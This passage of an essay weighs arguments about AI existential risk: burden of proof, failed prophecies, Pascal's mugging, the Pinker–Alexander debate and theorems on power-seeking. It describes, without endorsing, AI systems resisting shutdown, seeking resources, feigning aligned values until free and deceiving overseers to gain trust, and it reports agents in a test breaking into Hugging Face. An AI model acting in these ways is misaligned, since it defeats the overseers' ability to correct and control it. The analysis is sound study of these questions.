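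### Who goes first, and how much they must show

"Burden of proof" can mean the duty to give reasons first, or the standard those reasons have to meet. The duty falls on whoever asks other people to change what they believe or do. If someone says a bridge is about to collapse, others can ask why before they inspect it. Carlsmith and others have met this duty by setting out premises that anyone can dispute. A reader who still answers "prove it" is asking for a higher standard and should say what that standard is. Sceptics have the same duty when they make their own claims, such as Jensen Huang's claim that the danger is zero.

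The right standard of proof depends on how bad a mistake would be. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts. An emergency room treats many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack victims, because sending a real victim home could kill him. A criminal court lets some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse. So a doctor can be right to treat a patient when a judge who was equally unsure would be right to acquit.

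Someone who is only deciding what to believe doesn't need a cut-off, because belief comes in degrees. She needs much stronger evidence to agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence will kill everyone than to agree with Carlsmith that there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe.

Funding research on AI risk requires only a little more justification than holding a belief about it, because the worst result is some wasted money and talent. Many sceptics accept this. Hanania is glad that some people work on the problem, and Cowen has paid for some of that work through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

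Halting AI development would restrict what millions of people may do, so it needs the strongest case of all, including the public justification that Narayanan and Kapoor demand in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

Defenders of the precautionary principle would shift the burden of proof to developers. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* traces the principle to the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed that a lack of "full scientific certainty" was no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. But the declaration covers only "cost-effective" measures, so somebody still has to compare a measure's cost with the harm it would prevent.

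Price suggests commercial flying, with roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could end the species. He wants AI to be much safer than the space shuttle, for which NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of loss, while its engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100. If governments required developers to prove that the risk from AI was as low as Price's limit, nobody could build advanced AI, because no available evidence could establish a probability that small. Price's principle is more convincing as a reason to take the danger seriously and study it, which is how he mostly uses it.

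### What makes a claim extraordinary

Koçak and colleagues find two premises in Marc Andreessen's case against AI risk. He states that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof", and he tacitly assumes that claims of AI destroying humanity are extraordinary.

The first premise makes sense as a statement about starting probabilities. The less likely a claim is to begin with, the higher the likelihood ratio of the evidence must be to make it believable. The table shows the ratio needed to reach various probabilities.

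| Starting probability | To reach 1% | To reach 5% | To reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | already above | already above | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 53 | 999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 10,000 | about 53,000 | about 1,000,000 |

Someone who starts by giving the catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance needs evidence about 10 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false to reach 1 percent, and about 1,000 times more probable to reach 50 percent. The stronger evidence can come from several smaller findings, since three independent findings that are each 10 times more probable if the claim is true are together 1,000 times more probable.

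The second premise is harder to assess because people can choose a starting probability in many ways. *Forecasting transformative AI* (Karnofsky, 2021) addresses the reaction that such forecasts are too wild to believe. At the time, Karnofsky co-led Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked. He thinks people who find a claim too wild usually have in mind some simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. For example, a founder who says her company will become the next Google has to explain how it differs from the millions of start-ups that did not.

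Karnofsky argued that AI would probably transform the world this century, and that this might make it the most important century in history. A simple objection is that if every century is equally likely to be the most important, and humanity's past and future together last between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, the chance that it is this one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky replied that this century is not a random one, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history combined. He admitted that this left his own estimate about a hundred times higher than the starting point, so he still had to give evidence.

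Another method estimates the chance of human-level AI using only how long people have tried to build it, how much effort they have put in, and their lack of success by 2021. It gave 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. These figures aren't tiny, because serious attempts began only in 1956 and much of the total effort would come in the following decades. A third approach uses economic growth, which has stayed at a few percent a year for two centuries. Karnofsky thought this was a good reason to doubt that AI would transform everything before 2036, but less of a reason to doubt later dates, because growth had sped up over longer stretches of history.

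Karnofsky told Cowen in an email, printed in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), that such analyses mainly rebut the idea of "a giant burden of proof". He noted that his own foundation had produced most of them. They rebut that idea only for the arrival of powerful AI. A sceptic can accept that such AI is coming and still think it an extraordinary claim that it would destroy or permanently disempower humanity, since no technology has done that before.

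### The record of failed prophecies

Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026) describes a century of apocalyptic predictions. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that bombing would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. The Second World War killed around 7 percent of Europeans, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. In 1950 Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction, popularised the idea of cobalt bombs that could make the planet radioactive, but nobody built one. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that industry would run out of raw materials and poison the world.

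Landau-Taylor sees a recurring cycle. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some then jump from "possible in principle" to "happening soon" with much weaker arguments. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the remaining caveats. After 20 or 30 years the public loses interest, though no one has refuted the original idea. He thinks AI is now going through this cycle.

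James A. Lewis makes a blunter version of the argument in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He describes AI as the newest in a string of panics and says every one was mistaken. He notes that some writers in the early 1970s thought the Earth could not support 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. He also cites a pundit who warned in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. By Lewis's figure, Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. This is an odd example of a false alarm, because the pundit overstated the deaths but was right that a terrible pandemic could come.

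The two men also disagree about whether nuclear war belongs on the list. Landau-Taylor includes it, but Lewis calls nuclear weapons the one technology that posed a real existential threat, and says that governments reduced the threat by dismantling their arsenals. If Lewis is right, a warning can be about a real danger even if the disaster never happens.

Landau-Taylor's conclusion is more careful than Lewis's. He says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and that technology's destructive power has grown since 1918. He asks for an argument that covers every step, including the step from "possible" to "soon". Lewis writes that the question is not whether the people who warn about AI are right, "since they are not", and spends most of the article on why they might say such things.

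Scott Alexander argues on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that a list of false alarms proves little unless someone shows that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubts that anyone has. People worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, for example, and both did enormous harm. He admits that his own side makes the same mistake when it cites Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy as if one failed prediction showed that another would fail.

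### Disasters nobody is left to record

The record of false alarms also can't include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. Suppose there are 100 safe worlds, where no technology threatens extinction, and 100 dangerous ones, each of which develops ten technologies with a 10 percent chance apiece of killing everyone. All the safe worlds survive, along with about 35 of the dangerous ones. Historians in every surviving world, including the dangerous ones, would find only false alarms in their past.

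People disagree about how much this weakens the record. Some reason that survivors would see such a record in either kind of world, so they can learn nothing from it. Others reason that they could be living in any of the 135 worlds, 100 of which (74 percent) are safe, so the record is as reassuring as it first seemed.

This reply also applies only to predictions of extinction. Billions of people would have survived Ehrlich's famines and could have written about them, so the absence of those famines is evidence that he was wrong. The same is true of any predicted collapse that would leave survivors to record it, which includes most of Landau-Taylor's cases.

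### Dangers people averted

Some prophecies failed because people acted on them, and these should not be counted as false alarms. Landau-Taylor himself says that most wealthy countries required industry to clean up its waste in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He credits industry with solving these problems, but companies installed much of the equipment because governments made them.

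People who warn of disasters can abuse this reply by claiming credit whenever one doesn't happen. To use it fairly, they need evidence that the warning led to a change and that the change prevented the harm. Ehrlich has a weak claim on both counts, because farmers in India were already planting high-yielding wheat when his book came out.

A warning can also come too early. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) gives the example of a patient who wants to try 100 milligrams of an experimental drug. His doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. If the same happens at 200 and 300 milligrams, the patient may stop listening to the doctor just before he reaches a lethal dose. In the AI version, quoted in a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, safety researchers worry about models trained with 10^23 calculations, then 10^24, and each time the models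 turn out to be safe.

If the doctor said that 100 milligrams would kill him, she was wrong, and he should trust her less. If she said there was a 2 percent chance, one safe dose should barely lower his trust in her. People who warn about each new AI model should state a probability each time, so that others can tell later which kind of warning they gave.

### Technologies or conquerors

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone compares a new case to, and people can get almost any starting probability by choosing a different class. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander shows this with two rough counts. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none killed humanity, which suggests a risk near 0 percent. But a more intelligent human-like species has succeeded an older one about a dozen times, and the older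 one always disappeared, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. He calls trading such examples "reference class tennis".

One reason to judge AI by the record of past technologies is that AI is plainly a technology. But a hundred harmless inventions don't justify putting the probability of disaster at zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate such probabilities, adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the record. That gives 1 disaster in 102 inventions, or about 1 percent. With 10,000 inventions on the list, the estimate falls to about 0.01 percent, so it depends heavily on what counts as an invention. The larger weakness of the comparison is that printing presses and steam engines don't make plans or act to prevent people from switching them off. If future AI systems do, earlier inventions are a poor guide to them.

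The other class is encounters between groups of very unequal power. Humans have driven many animal species to extinction, usually without meaning to, and colonial powers have taken land and self-government from weaker peoples. This class has the feature of AI that worries people, but it has at least as many problems. In Alexander's succession of species, the older one may sometimes have evolved into the newer one instead of losing to it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but could not control or destroy all the mice around them. According to an argument on the blog of the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, foragers wiped out most of the large mammals humans have driven to extinction, without even having a concept of extinction. If so, the damage came from power, which an intelligent system might or might not have.

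The encounters that people remember also tend to be those that ended badly. More importantly, the weaker side never designed the stronger one, tested it beforehand or decided what to connect it to. Relying on this class assumes that these advantages will not help, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. The classes can suggest where to start, but anyone who picks one has to defend the choice by arguing about how AI will behave.

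### "Nobody knows, so it will be fine"

Alexander named the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in reply to Cowen's *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). The fallacy is to argue that because the situation is completely uncertain, all will be well.

Cowen also argues in his essay that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels could foresee what they would bring. He thinks people who keep thinking about the question talk themselves into pessimism because destruction is easier to imagine than a working future society. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He expects the objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground is not an option, since the stable world Americans are used to is ending anyway. He adds that AI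 could help with other existential risks, and that China may build it first if Americans wait.

Alexander considers three ways to argue from this uncertainty to the conclusion that we are safe, and tests them on a hypothetical hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The first argument is that disasters that kill everyone are rare, so people should assume the risk is low unless there is strong evidence otherwise. But nobody has encountered such a ship before, so there is no obvious record from which to estimate the risk.

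The second is that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. The aliens might want to trade, study us, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus. If someone lists 100 outcomes and treats them as equally likely, the chance that the aliens kill everyone is 1 percent. If they add another 100 harmless outcomes, the chance falls to 0.5 percent, even though nothing about the ship has changed.

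The third is that an unproven danger counts as zero. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence of spread between humans, before anyone had studied the question. A reader of his blog described the general problem as a dispute over whether to assume safety until someone proves danger, or the reverse.

These replies count against Cowen's statement that existential risk from AI is a "distant possibility", because if he is radically agnostic, he cannot know how distant it is. Radical agnosticism is also hard to reconcile with his view that AI's benefits will considerably outweigh its harms. A comment in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* adds that people can sometimes predict a particular failure without knowing a technology's long-term effects, as when engineers warn that a particular nuclear plant design might melt down.

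Alexander's replies don't answer Cowen's separate claim that stopping would be no safer. That claim rests on checkable premises about China and international cooperation, and it would matter even if the risk were high. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes a simpler statement of his doubts, that he has "never been convinced" AI will destroy the world. This is an ordinary claim about the evidence and involves no fallacy.

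People worried about AI can make the opposite mistake. Alexander writes that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. But suppose someone is totally uncertain whether AI will kill everyone, leave people alive but powerless, or leave them in charge. Only one of these can happen, so she can't give each 50 percent. She could give each a third, but if one outcome were split in two, equal shares would become a quarter. Ignorance doesn't show that the risk is 50 percent or that it is negligible.

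### When a small probability is enough

A decision can be reasonable without proof in either direction. The usual rule is to act when the probability of a disaster, multiplied by the loss the action would avert, exceeds the cost of acting. If *p* is the probability, *L* the loss, *r* the share of the risk that the measure removes and *C* its cost, the rule is:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

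The right-hand side of the second version is the threshold, the lowest probability at which the measure is worth its cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government is considering a research programme that costs $2 billion and removes 2 percent of the risk, and a three-year pause in AI development that costs $1.5 trillion and removes 30 percent.

| Measure | Threshold if the loss is 10 trillion dollars | Threshold if the loss is 100 trillion dollars |
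|---|---|---|
| Research programme | 1% | 0.1% |
| Three-year pause | 50% | 5% |

For the pause and the smaller loss, the calculation is 1.5 / (0.3 × 10), or 50 percent. A government that puts the probability at 10 percent should fund the research whichever loss it expects, but order the pause only if it expects the larger one. So two people who agree about the probability can disagree about a pause because one expects a terrible but recoverable disaster and the other expects the end of humanity.

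Cowen's argument about China concerns *r*, how much of the risk a pause would remove. If a pause only lets a less careful developer take the lead, it might remove none of the risk or even add to it, and then no probability of catastrophe would be high enough to justify it. Someone who wants a pause must therefore show both that the danger is serious and that a pause would work.

The rule also explains why a sensible policy can produce a long list of failed prophecies. If a precaution is worth taking against a 1 percent chance of disaster, and people take it against 100 separate dangers that each carry that chance, about 99 of the disasters would not have happened even without the precaution. Critics could truthfully call nearly every alarm false even though the policy was right.

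### Pascal's mugging

The threshold for acting falls as the possible loss grows, and this is a problem when the loss is astronomical. Some writers count all the people who might live in the next billion years, which makes almost any sacrifice look justified by almost any probability of extinction.

Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. Bostrom later used the name for a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him a fantastic reward. The same trick works with threats. Suppose a stranger demands 10 dollars and threatens to do a million billion dollars of damage if you refuse. If you think there is one chance in a trillion that he means it and can do it, your expected loss from refusing is 1,000 dollars, so under the rule you should pay. If you find him less credible, he can threaten more damage to make up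 for it.

This reasoning goes wrong because nobody can tell one chance in a trillion from one in a thousand trillion, and the result depends on the difference. Paying the stranger might also provoke a disaster, with a probability just as small and unknowable. Ignoring probabilities below some cut-off would avoid the problem, but it would also mean ignoring a thousand separate one-in-a-million risks that together amount to about one in a thousand. Alexander concedes that nobody has a good theory of where the rule stops working.

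Whether AI risk is a case of Pascal's mugging depends on the probability a person gives it. Carlsmith's 5 percent is too high to count, and so is the 1 percent that the superforecasters gave to all six of his premises being true, which is about the risk NASA's engineers saw in a shuttle launch. These figures may have little basis, but anyone who accepts them is dealing with an ordinary kind of risk. The objection does apply to someone who puts the probability at one in a billion and still demands a pause because so many future lives are at stake. It also applies to someone who won't defend any probability and says that even the tiniest chance is enough.

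### The cost of a wrong alarm

The rule can also mislead people who ignore the benefits lost by delaying AI. Hanania expects AI to be a great benefit if it does not destroy humanity, and he worries that frightened politicians will delay that benefit indefinitely. He cites nuclear power as a precedent. Public fear helped stop many countries from building reactors, and they burned more coal and gas instead, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Carlsmith was encouraged by some of the same history because it showed that accidents can make governments act, but Hanania thinks it shows that governments can act too strongly and for too long.

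The comparison with nuclear power has limits. A reactor accident can be terrible, but it doesn't end humanity, and a country that was too cautious about reactors can build them later. Building them later doesn't bring back the people the extra pollution killed in the meantime, though, and a long delay to AI might likewise lead to deaths that better medicine could have prevented.

Lewis fears that rules written in a panic would hold back economies and hurt poor people more than elites, though his main example of a mistaken fear is mass unemployment, not extinction. In *Frontier Panic*, Wakefield (2026) argues that alarm about AI has replaced alarm about climate, and that safety rules may let a few companies and officials decide what everyone else can experiment with. She accepts that some of the risks are real, and mentions a hack of the Pentagon and a giant breach of privacy.

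Hanania adds that slowing AI could be an existential risk too, if people then lack the intelligence they need to stop a superbug or prevent a nuclear war. This risk belongs in the calculation, but he gives no probability for it. Sceptics who use this argument have the same burden of proof as the people they criticise, so they should say how likely such a disaster is and how much AI would reduce the danger.

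## The premises on which informed people disagree

Steven Pinker used to object to the stack of assumptions as a whole, but by September 2026 he was naming the ones he doubted. His earlier complaint, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), was that people who fear AI lay out a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another".

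On 20 September, Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), on the grounds that formal debates reward put-downs and force a complex issue into two sides. He still called most doom scenarios "preposterous", but he also gave four arguments. Alexander answered them within days, and Pinker published a much longer reply in November.

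The argument that people will lose control of AI needs three premises. AI has to far exceed people, some of the resulting systems have to have dangerous goals, and people have to fail to notice or stop them. The claim that humanity will go extinct needs a fourth, that losing control would kill everyone. Each premise raises questions of different kinds:

| Premise | Conceptual question | Empirical question | Question of timing |
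|---|---|---|---|
| AI will far exceed people | Is intelligence one thing that can keep increasing? | Where will progress level off? | How long will any missing breakthroughs take? |
| Such systems will have dangerous goals | What counts as having a goal? | What goals does training produce? | How capable must a system be before such goals show? |
| People will fail to notice or stop them | Is a disaster caused by human error a danger from AI? | How often do safeguards catch faults? | Will AI spread over years or decades? |
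| Loss of control will mean extinction | Is permanent loss of power an existential catastrophe if people survive? | Could an attack or accident reach everyone? | By 2030, or much later? |

### Is intelligence one thing?

Pinker doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can rise from animals to people to machines. Alexander replies with evidence from tests of animals and AI. Psychologists have found that rats who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and researchers have reported similar patterns in primates and birds. For AI, he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering.

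Alexander also recalls a 2017 joke paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues pretended to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. They argued that "large" is too vague to compare people with machines, since a snake, for example, is long but not tall. But a cruise ship is clearly larger than a person. Alexander thinks "intelligent" is similarly vague in close cases and clear in extreme ones.

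This answers the conceptual objection well but leaves the empirical question open. Older children are better than younger ones at both spelling and arithmetic, though practising spelling doesn't improve arithmetic. Similarly, newer AI models may be better at everything because developers gave them more computing power and more text on every subject. The 80 percent figure therefore doesn't guarantee that future gains in programming will come with equal gains in planning or persuasion, which matter more to the argument for loss of control.

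Alexander concedes that AI is better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and that progress will level off eventually. He argues that nobody has a good reason to expect it to do so just before AI reaches human ability. That is true, but it doesn't show that the limit is far above human ability. He would need a further argument for that, such as that a data centre can keep growing while a skull limits the size of a brain.

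The other half of Pinker's objection is that any intelligent system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. A drug trial that has to follow patients for a year can't be finished sooner, however clever its designer. This is a strong reason to doubt stories in which a new superintelligence works out all of science in an afternoon. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a system could quickly become good at hacking, where it can run thousands of experiments in an hour, or at persuasion, where it may have millions of conversations to learn from.

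Pinker and Alexander have disagreed about this for years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took part in an earlier debate, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022) that Pinker and Gary Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. GPT-3 failed, for example, to add one trophy to the two already on a table. Alexander predicted that larger models would get such questions right, and they did. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening had been alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially.

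Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter. His mistake is a reason to be more cautious about his expectations for the next models, but it has no bearing on his argument about goals, which doesn't depend on those forecasts.

### Newport's missing innovations

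Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, objects mainly to the idea that superintelligence is near. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he writes, "We have no idea how to create such machines". He thinks they may be impossible, and that if they are possible, developers still lack many key innovations. He thinks making language models larger won't be nearly enough. AI companies hope their models will find the missing innovations by programming better versions of themselves, but Newport dismisses this as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

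The age of that idea is no reason to reject it. Newport's claim about missing innovations is more useful, but it would be easier to test if he listed them. If he said, for example, that language models cannot learn new skills on the job, readers could watch for one that does.

Several readers objected in the comments that progress has been too fast to justify his confidence. One said that AI had gone from below 2 percent to a complete solution within the year on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released the puzzles in March 2026, humans could solve all of them and the best of the leading models scored 0.5 percent, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from the foundation, reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model. The model scored 62.7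 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the game. Only the second score supports the reader's claim of a complete solution, but even the first is a very large gain in six months.

Another commenter replied that benchmarks are self-contained tests of knowledge and don't measure raw intelligence. The objection about knowledge doesn't apply to ARC-AGI-3, which tests discovery more than knowledge. But its puzzles are self-contained. Each has a definite solution and a quick way to check whether the player has found it, unlike most of the work of running a company or a war.

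A broader measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many different tests. Alexander uses it as a kind of IQ score for AI. Epoch gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 125.8 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and OpenAI's September model a score of 167 in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so predictions that progress would stall over those two years were wrong. The steady pace also shows no sign yet of the sudden acceleration that some people expect from AI improving itself. But the index has no mark for human ability, so it can't be used to tell when AI will surpass people, let alone far exceed them.

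Alexander also mentions the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe moving fluids. OpenAI says an unreleased model has solved it. If mathematicians confirm the proof, it will be hard to argue that language models can only rearrange what people already know. But the achievement would be in mathematics, where a finished proof can be checked line by line.

One of Newport's readers argues that superintelligence is impossible by any definition. The reader reasons that some statements in any fixed system of axioms can be neither proved nor disproved, so no machine can both avoid all mistakes and outdo humans at every problem. They accept that a machine could make fewer mistakes than people in most fields, but think this should be called artificial general intelligence. The dispute is about terminology, because the argument for loss of control depends on a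 system that can outplan and outmanoeuvre people, even if it leaves many theorems unproved.

This premise would become more plausible if AI systems started to finish open-ended projects that occupy expert teams for months, including projects where success is hard to measure. It would become less plausible if the leading models stopped improving for several years while companies kept increasing their spending. Neither result would settle whether such systems are dangerous, because a system can far outperform humans at a task and remain under their control, as chess programs have for decades.

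### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Pinker thinks that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire for power. A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quotes an earlier remark in which he ridicules the idea that an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that being clever and wanting something are different things, and that people confuse the two because evolution produced both in the same animal.

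Pinker and Nick Bostrom largely agree that intelligence does not determine a machine's goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine might be aimed at gaining power, making paper clips or doing very little. It follows both that nobody should count on a superintelligence being kind, as Bostrom concludes, and that nobody should assume it will be aggressive, as Pinker concludes.

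The worried side therefore needs another reason to expect conflict. Instrumental convergence is supposed to provide it, since staying switched on and gaining resources would serve almost any goal. This reasoning doesn't require a lust for domination, and the journalist Singal likewise explains in his guide to the dispute, *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, that a machine would not need malice to kill people. The commenter who quoted Pinker thought Pinker had not understood the argument, and another was saddened that Pinker had debated the subject for years without showing familiarity with it.

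Pinker also finds it absurd that a machine could be brilliant enough to take over the world yet stupid enough to misunderstand a request for paper clips. This was a good objection to stories about machines that follow orders too literally, and language models have strengthened it because they usually grasp what people mean. But a system can understand what people want without caring about it, as a swindler does with his victims. Its skill at interpreting requests therefore doesn't settle what training has made it care about.

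The argument from instrumental convergence is weakest in the step from having a reason to seek power to acting on that reason. Office workers have a reason to want larger budgets, but most don't commit fraud to get them, because they care about other things and might be caught. Extra power is also less useful to a system with a limited goal, such as booking a train ticket by noon. Bostrom replies that limited goals may still be unsafe, because even a machine that wanted exactly one million paper clips could keep acquiring resources to make sure it had counted correctly. Whether a real system would do this depends on how it pursues its goals.

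### What "goal-directed" means

In Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that "goal-directed" covers very different kinds of system. At one extreme is a utility maximiser, which gives every possible outcome a score and always takes the action with the highest expected score. In symbols, it chooses the action *a* that makes this sum as large as possible:

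Σ P(*o*|*a*) × U(*o*)

Here *o* stands for each possible outcome, P(*o*|*a*) for its probability if the system takes action *a*, and U(*o*) for its score. Suppose a maximiser is 99.9 percent sure that it has booked the right ticket, and taking over a power station would make it 99.91 percent sure. If its scores don't penalise the takeover, it will go ahead. Maximisers can also come into conflict even when their goals seem compatible. Red cubes could satisfy both a maximiser whose goal is to make everything red and one whose goal is to make everything a cube, but the two might still fight over the energy needed to make the cubes.

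No physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculation is too large. Grace calls everything short of that a pseudo-agent and places pseudo-agents on a spectrum. A thermostat is near one end. A device that opens and closes the windows might be further along, and one that builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit would be much further along. A household robot could run on a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might keep the house tidy without looking for new ways to do so, and it would have no reason to turn itself into a maximiser.

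The arguments for expecting goal-directed AI may support only a mild kind of goal-seeking, while the argument for catastrophe needs a strong kind. Companies want systems that can take an objective and work out the steps themselves. But if systems that strongly maximise an objective tend to cause trouble, customers have a reason to prefer milder ones, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace admits that the market would probably still choose more agency than is good for society, since some of the harm would fall on people other than the customers.

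Grace also doubts that systems will inevitably make themselves more consistent. Some theorists argue that an agent with contradictory preferences loses out and so has a reason to correct them. Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and decides to value them the same as pears. Its preferences are still circular, because it now prefers bananas to pears, pears to apples and apples to bananas. She thinks such failures are probably rarer than successful corrections, but nobody knows how strong the pressure towards consistency is or how much consistency a disaster would require.

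Her essay is unusually useful because she describes how the world would look if each of her objections were right. In one world, AI systems trade shares, direct traffic and try to make Walmart profitable. They plan, but they don't try to control everything for the sake of their goals, and they rarely do anything shocking. In another, most customers want systems that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture, and companies have no trouble avoiding agents.

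By 2026 the second world looked unlikely, because companies were deliberately building agents and millions of software developers were using them. The first still resembled everyday experience with AI. The July break-in at Hugging Face counts somewhat against it, because the agents pursued an ordinary objective in a shocking way. But they were trying to succeed in a test, and nothing known about the incident suggests that they had the goal of controlling everything else.

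Grace also questions whether a system's goals would have to match human values exactly. People's values differ from one another, so there is already a range that most people can live with, and society widens it by giving even bad people reasons to behave. She calls the distance between an AI's values and its training target *d*. Showing that *d* is above zero doesn't settle whether it is small enough.

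She compares learning human values to learning to draw faces. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, and a philosopher who writes down human values may leave out something just as important, such as the dislike of endless repetition. Image programs trained on many photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. If AI learns values as well as it learned faces, the result might be close enough.

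The comparison works best for knowledge of values. Users of a drawing program want only good faces, but a program that describes kindness accurately may not act kindly. Grace acknowledges a related danger, that training might accidentally create a system with other goals that pretends to share its makers' values until it is free to act. In that case *d* could be almost any size. Evidence about whether models keep the same aims and behaviour when they believe nobody is watching would support or undermine her optimism.

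### Theorems about power

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that intelligent agents will tend to seek power. A small example shows how such a proof can work. Suppose an agent can either let its owner switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the same random process assigns a value to each of the four outcomes, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent does better by staying on in three cases out of four. If staying on gave it 99 outcomes to choose from, it would do better in 99 cases out of 100.

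Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most reward functions keeps more options open. A reward function assigns a value to each state of the world. The result doesn't depend on the agent having any particular goal or any human instincts.

In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this and similar proofs fall well short of showing that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. Even if power would be useful to an agent, the agent may not pursue it, or may not pursue it so far that people permanently lose control.

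The small example has all of these gaps. "Power" there means having three options instead of one, which is far less than control of the world. The calculation also assumes an agent that always finds the best strategy, and a trained model may not. Most importantly, it uses goals picked at random, which is not how developers choose them. If developers succeed in making the agent value obedience to the switch above everything else, it will let itself be switched off every time, however many other goals would have led it to stay on.

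A defender of the theorems can answer that developers only partly control what a model learns. If training leaves some of the model's goals to chance, the count of possible goals matters again. This is a fair answer, but it turns a mathematical dispute into an empirical one about how much training leaves to chance. If unprompted power-seeking appeared regularly in models from different developers and persisted despite attempts to train it out, Thorstad's objections would matter much less.

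### Would people notice and stop it?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who criticised the use of probabilities in policy, compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect it to have enormous effects, but over decades. Researchers may invent a new method quickly, but other people then have to turn it into products, and companies, hospitals and governments have to reorganise their work around those products. These organisations change slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

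Narayanan and Kapoor think this delay will give people time to learn from failures. They also object to treating control as a matter of getting a model's goals right. Engineers already limit what software can access, monitor it, and build in ways to shut it down, and can do the same with AI. An AI system would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones, and one that pursued its goals with no common sense would fail in those minor jobs.

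One possible reply is that a deceptive system would do well in the minor jobs to get the important ones. Another is that slow adoption doesn't protect people from an accident inside an AI company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so the attack didn't depend on a hospital or government adopting them first. Singal adds that OpenAI didn't notice the attack until Hugging Face told it.

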